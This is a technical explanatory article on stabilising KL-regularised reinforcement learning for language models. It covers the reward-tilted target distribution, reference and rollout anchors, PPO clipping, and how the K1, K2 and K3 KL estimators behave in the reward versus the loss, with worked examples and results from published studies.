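# Stabilising reward-based and KL-regularised training of language models

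## The objective, its target distribution and what stability means

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Developers usually apply it to a model that already writes fluently after learning to predict text from very large collections of writing. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, or from a check, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running a program's tests. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

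Training for reward alone tends to damage the model's writing and narrow its range, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. A few lines of algebra give a formula for the target distribution, which is the distribution over responses that maximises this combined objective. Reaching it by training is harder, because runs can break down partway or lose variety that the target distribution has. Work on these problems is distributional in that it shapes the distribution over responses. It differs from "distributional RL", which models the distribution of returns and which Murphy (2025) covers separately in *Reinforcement Learning*.

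### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far the network computes a vector, the pre-logit, and turns it into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, so that token $v$ with logit $z_v$ gets

$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

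Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, but no token's probability reaches exactly zero. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model, seen as this distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$, is called the policy.

Plain reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J(\pi)$, the average of $r(x,y)$ over responses that the policy itself writes. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights:

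$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The software samples responses and adjusts the weights to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The reward need not be differentiable, so a pass-or-fail test will do. However, the gradient estimate is noisy. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, and the difference is called the advantage. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under the policy is zero, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

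Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, takes its baseline from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 2.65. If all eight get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. Lambert notes a drawback, which is that a hard prompt with a single correct answer may be one of the most useful to learn from.

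The gradient takes a revealing form if one treats whole responses as the entries of a single large softmax. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is then

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big).$$

A response gets an upward push when it scores above the current average. The push is proportional to how often the policy already produces that response, so a rare response gets almost none, however good it is.

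### The tilted target

A policy that maximised expected reward perfectly would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or share it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and flawed reward functions, because it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Any probability on a lower-reward response reduces expected reward, so the objective favours removing it. From here on, "loss of diversity" means this narrowing, and "collapse" means a lasting failure of training in which reward crashes and outputs turn random or repetitive.

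The standard correction subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually the model as it stood before reward training:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. This version is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's own samples; the forward KL averages over the reference's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Real runs can only estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, which brings difficulties of its own, but the exact objective is simple to solve. Writing both terms as one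 sum over responses gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add to one. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs that:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

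Substituting this back leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^\star$. The maximum is at $\pi^\star$, where that divergence is zero. In *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls $\pi^\star$ the "reward-tilted reference", shortened here to "tilted target". The tilt adds $r/\beta$ to each response's logit.

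Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 1. At $\beta=1$ the unnormalised weights are 0.7, $0.2e\approx0.544$ and $0.1e\approx0.272$, which add up to 1.515. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the second row of the table. The last column shows entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

| Distribution | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
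|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.80 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.462 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.538 | 1.03 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.760 | 1.03 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.64 |

B stays twice as likely as C in every row. The ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target is their ratio under the reference times $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, which is 1 when the rewards are equal. So the target neither evens out the probabilities of the two correct answers nor drops the rarer one. Under reward maximisation alone, any split of the probability between B and C would be optimal, including always producing B.

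With a small $\beta$, the penalised objective is nearly as flat as the unpenalised one. By the identity above, a policy scores lower than the target by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the target. At $\beta=0.01$, a policy that always wrote B and never C would score about 0.004 lower, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Sampling noise would hide a difference of that size, and the reward curve would not show it at all. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for training under a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The optimum is unique and is again a tilt of the reference. Any policy within the same limit whose expected reward falls short by $\epsilon$ lies within $\epsilon/\beta$ of the optimum in KL, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength that corresponds to the limit. This bound becomes looser as $\beta$ shrinks.

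The formula applies whatever the source of the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses it for both human preferences and verifiable rewards, but cautions that the algorithms in use optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective. Korbak and colleagues (2022) read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can go wrong without the other. They concede, however, that it gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, develops the Bayesian view further and treats KL-penalised training as one case of a broader family of methods that match a policy to a chosen target.

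Nobody can compute the target directly for a real model, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The difficulty is plainer at the level of a single token. After a partial response $s$, the target's probability for the next token $v$ is

$$\pi^\star(v\mid x,s)=\pi_{\rm ref}(v\mid x,s)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,s,v\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,s\big]},$$

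where the expectations run over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Choosing one token correctly requires knowing how well the reference would do from there on. Training gets round this by sampling.

Training can be slow even without sampling error. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt, where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. They prove that gradient ascent with exact gradients can still need a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model does not fix this at any strength. At first the expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and the gradient is then too small to raise that probability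 quickly.

The logit formula shows how stalling can begin. Take three responses with probabilities 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is about 0.77, and the gradients on the three logits are 0.039, 0.089 and −0.128. The logit of the common, nearly best response rises more than twice as fast as that of the best one, and because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best response loses probability on the first step. The KL penalty does not prevent this at the start, since its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference. The theorem is a worst-case result for a policy with one free parameter per response, so it establishes that stalling is possible but not how often it happens in a large network.

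### The reference anchor and the rollout anchor

Most runs involve a second earlier copy of the model, the rollout policy $\pi_{\rm old}$, which generated the current batch of responses and is usually only a few updates behind. Its samples reliably reflect the current policy only while the two remain similar, and the set of policies close enough for that is called the trust region. Many algorithms therefore keep the policy near $\pi_{\rm old}$ as well as, or instead of, near $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The two restraints look alike but have quite different effects, which are clearest in an idealised setting where the reward is fixed and every round of training finds its exact optimum.

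Start with the rollout anchor alone, at strength $\eta$. In round $k$ the policy maximises expected reward minus $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy at the start of the round. The algebra is the same as before with $\pi_k$ in the reference's place, so $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{r/\eta}$. The tilts multiply, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\,e^{k r/\eta}.$$

Huang and colleagues derive this path, and *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) sets up the same kind of step separately for each token. Both write the strength as $1/\eta$, so their $\eta$ is a step size, the inverse of the $\eta$ used here. Running $k$ rounds at strength $\eta$ gives the same policy as a single tilt with $\beta=\eta/k$. The effective penalty therefore keeps falling as training continues, and the policy concentrates on the highest reward, which a stronger rollout anchor delays but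 does not prevent.

With both anchors, each round maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

Collecting the logarithms gives a single KL divergence with coefficient $\beta+\eta$, and its minimum is

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto \pi_{\rm ref}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;\pi_k^{\,\eta/(\beta+\eta)}\;e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

The target of each round is a weighted geometric mean of the two anchor policies, multiplied by an exponential of the reward. If $L_k$ denotes $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\rm ref})$, ignoring constants that the normalisation removes, and $w=\eta/(\beta+\eta)$, the update is $L_{k+1}=wL_k+r/(\beta+\eta)$. Setting $L_{k+1}=L_k$ gives $L=r/\beta$, which is the tilted target again, set by the reference anchor and independent of $\eta$. A run that starts from the reference has $L_k=(1-w^k)\,r/\beta$ after $k$ rounds, so a stronger rollout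 anchor (larger $\eta$) makes the policy approach this target more slowly.

In the three-response example, the probability of the unrewarded response A goes as follows.

| Round | Rollout anchor only (η = 1) | Both anchors (η = 1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.246 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.240 |

The first column passes through the target for $\beta=0.5$ at round 2 and keeps going, while the second settles at the target. With the rollout anchor alone, the ratio between B and C stays at its value in $\pi_0$, and nothing restores it if training accidentally distorts it. With both anchors, any departure from the target shrinks by the factor $w$ each round, so the reference gradually corrects such distortions.

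That repair can be very slow. With $\eta=10$ and $\beta=0.01$, the remaining distance in $L$ halves only about every 690 rounds, and for the first few hundred rounds the policy behaves much as it would without the reference anchor. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models leave the anchor out. A run without it has no tilted target with a fixed $\beta$, and its final policy depends on when training stops.

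Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest policy, so it acts like a slow-moving rollout anchor and the endpoint moves too. Huang and colleagues move the endpoint deliberately, because a strong penalty makes each stage easy to optimise and the resets let progress accumulate across stages. They prove that if every stage comes close enough to its own tilted target, the final policy approaches the best reward, and for most prompts the policy never becomes less than half as likely as the starting model to give a best response. Their full guarantees cover models that train only a linear layer over fixed features, and they do not ensure that responses stay varied.

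### The PPO objective and training-inference mismatch

Real algorithms seldom solve the rollout-anchored problem exactly. The most common substitute is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and whose basic form GRPO borrows. It starts from the importance ratio, the probability that the current policy gives a sampled token divided by the probability that the rollout policy gave it:

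$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Multiplying a token's advantage by this ratio corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the token. A ratio far from 1 can make the update destructively large, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the rollout policy gave a token a probability of 0.50. The token's gradient vanishes once its probability rises above 0.60 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 if the advantage is negative. Otherwise the ordinary gradient applies. This includes cases where the policy has moved the probability in the wrong direction, because the minimum then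 selects the unclipped term.

Clipping is a much cruder restraint than the KL term in the derivation above. It stops pushing a token's ratio past the boundary but does not pull it back, and one token's ratio is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved, a problem later methods try to fix. Huang and colleagues find in their setting that clipping limits the statistical harm from large importance ratios, while the KL penalty makes the optimisation tractable. They leave open whether clipping alone would be enough. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so a run that takes one step per batch never reaches the boundary. The number of steps varies widely in practice. Lambert reports that the DAPO recipe takes 16 steps per batch, while the Tülu 3 models took four at the two smaller sizes and one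 at 405 billion parameters, to keep training stable.

All this assumes that the software has the correct probabilities for the ratio. Large runs generate text with a program built for speed and compute gradients with another. The two programs differ in numerical precision, low-level code and how they divide work among processors, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This is the training-inference mismatch. It is distinct from the lag between an old copy of the weights and a new one, though a run usually has both. If the software takes the old probabilities from the generation program, the ratio differs from 1 even before any update. If it recomputes them in the training program, the ratio measures only the change in weights, and the mismatch goes uncorrected unless the developers add a separate term for it.

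Small differences per token can matter in long responses. A gap of 0.001 in log-probability that always leaned the same way would add up to 10 over ten thousand tokens, a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the whole response. If the gaps cancelled at random, the total would be nearer 0.1. The mismatch also biases the gradient. A baseline is harmless because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, but that holds only when the tokens come from the very distribution whose gradient the software takes. Lambert works through the extra term that appears otherwise. On the logit of token $v$ it comes to

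$$\bar A\,\big(\pi_{\rm gen}(v)-\pi_{\rm train}(v)\big),$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage at that point in the response. When $\bar A$ is positive the term draws the training program's probabilities towards the generator's. When it is negative it drives them further apart, and the gap can feed on itself.

### Signs of instability

The tilted target is the distribution where training ought to end, and it does not depend on the learning rate, batch size or numerical precision. Instability is a property of the path training takes towards that target. Four measurements recur in the evidence on whether a method reduces instability.

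The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector for a batch. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$, so a sudden spike points to large importance ratios or advantages, many tokens with gradients in the same direction, or amplification deeper in the network. Norms that keep growing are more worrying than a brief spike, which may be harmless.

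Entropy is harder to interpret, because the target has its own entropy and the policy's can rise or fall towards it without anything being wrong. In the three-response example, entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.03 as the policy approaches the target for $\beta=1$, and it would fall to 0.64 if $\beta$ went to zero. Murphy advises checking that entropy is not too small at the start, which would leave the model little to explore, and that it does not blow up over time. A fall towards zero suggests loss of diversity, while a sharp rise late in a run often means that the text is becoming random.

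A reward crash is a drop in average training reward from which the run does not recover. It is the clearest sign of collapse but also the last to appear. A policy can lose diversity without any drop in reward, as with the policy that always writes B.

The last measurement is the gap between the log-probabilities that the training and generation programs compute for the same sampled tokens. It includes the effects of both the numerical mismatch and any lag in the weights. Murphy relays a rule of thumb that results might be unstable if the estimated KL divergence between the two programs' distributions is above 0.01.

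Distance from the reference policy is a less reliable warning sign. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter model, with $\beta=0$, in which the KL divergence to the starting model rises and then fluctuates while the reward keeps improving, and he describes the curve as healthy. His account of TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, links instability more closely to the sampler. Instabilities were more common in tasks that took the model more than ten turns and did not appear in tasks that took fewer than five. A small KL penalty towards the reference made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero.

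## Estimating the KL penalty and choosing where it enters

The KL penalty is an average over every response the policy might write. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and responses of up to $T$ tokens, there are on the order of $V^T$ of these, so the software estimates the average from the responses it has already sampled. The log-ratio of a whole response splits into a sum over its tokens,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

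which needs only one log-probability per token from each model. Developers then have to choose a formula to apply to $\ell_t$, and whether to subtract the result from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser lowers. These look like details of implementation, but some combinations remove the penalty altogether and others have wrecked training runs.

### Three estimators

John Schulman described three formulas in a blog post, and practitioners call them K1, K2 and K3:

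$$K_1=\ell,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad K_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

For a token with policy probability 0.5 and reference probability 0.25, $\ell=\log 2$. K1 is then about 0.693, K2 about 0.240 and K3 about 0.193. To compare their averages, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, a and b. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The exact KL divergence is 0.144.

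| Estimator | Token a | Token b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| K2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| K3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

K1 has the correct mean, but its values can be positive or negative. K3 adds $e^{-\ell}-1$ to K1. This term averages to zero under the policy, so K3 keeps the correct mean, and it has a smaller spread and is never negative. K2 is 12% too high here, but its error becomes negligible when the two distributions are close.

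At the start of training the distributions are almost identical, which creates a rounding problem. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic where a true log-ratio of $10^{-8}$ is computed as zero because the two log-probabilities round to the same number before subtraction. K3 can round to zero even when the log-ratio is accurate. Amos gives rearranged formulas that preserve the small differences, but tests only the arithmetic, not its effect on training, where the reward gradient may well be much larger than these errors.

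### Why the right value can have the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and its value matters only for monitoring. Let $k$ be any of the estimators. Its average under the policy is $\sum_v\pi(v)\,k(v)$, and both factors depend on the weights. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The first part comes from the change in the estimate for a fixed token, and the second from the change in how often the policy picks that token. If $k$ is in the loss, automatic differentiation holds the sampled tokens fixed and computes only the first part. If $k$ is in the reward, the software treats it as a constant and the policy gradient includes only the second part.

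For K1 the first part is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero. K1 in the loss therefore does not pull the policy towards the reference on average, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe it as adding zero-mean noise. K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient. If the samples come from the reference instead of the policy, however, putting K1 in the loss with its sign reversed correctly estimates the gradient of the forward KL.

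Differentiating K2 gives $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, the same expression that K1 in the reward produces for a single token. K2 therefore has the right gradient, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL. According to Amos, Kimi k1.5 was trained using K2 in this way.

K3 in the loss, the form GRPO made popular, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla K_3]=-\sum_v\pi_{\rm ref}(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi).$$

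This is the gradient of the forward KL, although the value of K3 estimates the reverse KL. Tang and Munos call the pull towards the reference incidental, because it comes entirely from the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the average of K3 unchanged but multiplies the gradient by that constant.

The next table gives the expected gradient on the logit of token a, first for the two-token example and then for a policy that assigns probability 0.1 to token a where the reference assigns 0.5. A positive number means the penalty lowers the logit.

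| Estimator and placement | Policy 0.5, reference 0.25 | Policy 0.1, reference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.275 | −0.198 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.275 | −0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.275 | −0.198 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 | −0.400 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 | 0.202 |

The last row has the wrong sign in the second case. K3 is large whenever the two probabilities differ, in either direction, and is largest for tokens that the policy underuses. Deducting K3 from the reward makes these tokens even rarer, which raises their K3 further and can drive the policy away from the reference.

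### The optimum under forward KL

Replacing the reverse KL by the forward KL changes the distribution that training aims for. The new objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi)$. Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)/\pi(y)$, and at the maximum this must equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. Hence

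$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add to one. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the unrewarded response A ends up with these probabilities:

| β | Reverse KL (tilted target) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.289 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.068 |

With a strong penalty, the two targets are almost the same. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of bad responses falls exponentially in $1/\beta$ under the tilted target, but only in proportion to $\beta$ under the forward-KL target. B stays twice as likely as C under both.

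Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a problem with 100 possible responses and random rewards. Runs with K3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum and stopped getting closer to the tilted target. The formula applies only roughly to text, because a token-level K3 loss averages over next tokens drawn from the reference and partial responses drawn from the policy. Its gradient is therefore not the gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole responses.

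In their language-model runs, the choice mattered only when the two models were far apart. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned mathematics at $\beta=0.001$, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward for the same divergence. They then trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one by minimising the KL divergence alone. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily.

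The fastest reduction came from gradients that also count later tokens. An early token affects what the model writes afterwards, so the exact gradient for whole responses multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$ by $\ell_t+\ell_{t+1}+\dots+\ell_T$. Putting K1 in the reward includes this sum. A token-by-token penalty in the loss omits every term after $\ell_t$, even with K2.

### *A Comedy of Estimators*

The fullest comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, who tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They began with a toy model small enough for an exact answer. It generates binary sequences, and the probability of a one at each step is a logistic function of the number of ones so far. They drew 1,000 sequences from one such model, estimated the gradient of its KL divergence from a second, and repeated this 200 times. Only K1 in the reward had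 a consistently small bias. K3 in the reward had the largest bias, and K1 in the loss had a large bias but fairly low variance.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of at most 1,024 tokens from the current policy. The baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four.

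Putting K1 in the loss should have given the same results as training with no penalty, and it did in the runs that stayed stable. The Llama runs became unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. The Qwen run was unstable at $\beta=1$ and stable at 0.05, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about the values in between. Shah and colleagues suspect that the added noise caused the instability. But that noise grows with $\beta$, so it alone should not make the Llama run unstable at 0.05 and leave the one at 0.1 stable. Chance differences between runs may have contributed.

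With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partially or completely at every $\beta$. The authors point to K3's bias and variance, and the reversed sign in the table above suggests a more specific mechanism. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and both gave better results at lower $\beta$.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on harder mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. K1 in the reward scored higher throughout. At $\beta=0.05$ its average relative advantage was:

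| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, not in percentage points. One model gains more on science and the other on mathematics, so the results do not show that the correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar subjects.

A further test isolates the effect of the gradient better by putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the product rule, so the gradient is unbiased even with K3. With Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone and gave the best science scores, while K1 in the reward was best at mathematics. Correcting the gradient does not show that a penalty is useful, though. When Qwen3-4B was trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

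In the asynchronous runs, the generator produced samples while the trainer updated the weights, so the samples came from an older policy. Qwen3-4B was trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, with $\beta=0.005$ at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation. None of the four penalty gradients is exact with old samples, but in the two stable configurations a small, inexact pull towards a fixed model was enough to prevent the instability.

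### Why K3 in the loss stayed stable

When K3 is used in the loss, its expected gradient is that of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. For the logit of token $v$, this gradient is $\pi(v)-\pi_{\rm ref}(v)$. It lies between −1 and 1, is zero only where the two models agree, and always moves the logit in the direction that brings them together. Close to the reference, it is nearly the same as the reverse KL gradient. The bias therefore changes the strength of the penalty and the point where it balances the reward, but it does not cause the runaway effect that K3 has in the reward.

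Shah and colleagues measured how the two stable configurations changed the policy. Putting K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as its gradient would suggest, and putting K1 in the reward led to lower entropy. Both results are consistent with the two optima, since the forward KL optimum leaves more probability on unrewarded responses. They caution that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in scores.

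The bound applies only to averages over the current policy's samples. A single sampled token has the weight $1-\pi_{\rm ref}/\pi$, which has no lower limit. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.1, the weight is −99, whereas the weight in the correct gradient is $\ell\approx-4.6$. The current policy would produce that token about once in a thousand draws, so the average effect is modest. If the batch came from an older policy that gave the token probability 0.01, the token would appear ten times as often with the same weight.

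### Correcting for samples from the rollout policy

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, traced this problem to a missing factor in GRPO. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\rm old}$ to account for the age of the samples, but subtracts K3 without it. Their correction is to use $\rho K_3$. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$,

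$$\nabla(\rho K_3)=\rho\,\big(K_3+1-e^{-\ell}\big)\nabla\log\pi=\rho\,\ell\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The ratio corrects the sampling and also restores the missing second part of the gradient, so the penalty now follows the reverse KL. The exponentials cancel, and the weight in the example above goes from −99 to $0.1\times(-4.6)=-0.46$. This works only if the gradient passes through the ratio. If the software treats $\rho$ as a constant, the ratio still corrects for the age of the samples, but the penalty keeps the forward-KL gradient.

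DeepSeek-AI (2025) adopted this form of K3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. They argue that the original's unbounded weights produce noisy updates, which degrade the samples in later rounds and destabilise training. They introduced the K3 change together with several other stabilising changes, so its individual contribution is unclear. They also found that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that mathematics sometimes does better with a weak penalty or none.

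The results of Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the correction either. They trained Qwen3-4B with several losses derived in the same way, together with a modified clipping rule and a reference that they periodically replaced with the latest policy. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy after 400 steps was:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
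| Corrected loss, forward KL | 59.4% | 47.0% |
| Corrected loss, reverse KL | 45.4% | 52.6% |

The forward version led in one year and the reverse version in the other, which gives no reason to prefer either direction.

Using a separate ratio for each token is still an approximation, because each ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the text before it, which the older policy also wrote. An exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, but over thousands of tokens that product varies so much that the estimate is of little use.

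### Limits of putting the penalty in the reward

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises putting the KL penalty in the reward until software libraries include the importance-weighted K3 estimator. This can fail with standard GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the penalty to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they tried.

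GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. Their advantages would ordinarily be zero, but with the penalty in the reward, their rewards differ only in the KL term, and the division scales those differences up to a typical size of 1, however small $\beta$ is. Yao and colleagues give a more general explanation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the normalised advantage follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct response. Because this function is not linear, a penalty inside the reward changes the reward objective itself. Shah and colleagues used baselines without the division, which probably explains why the same placement worked for them.

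As a remedy, Yao and colleagues compute the advantage from the original reward and then subtract $\beta(\ell_t+\dots+\ell_T)$ for each token. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this gave a 63.9% chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 53.1% with no penalty and 51.3% with a penalty in the loss. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss did better, with 46.5% compared with 41.1% for their method.

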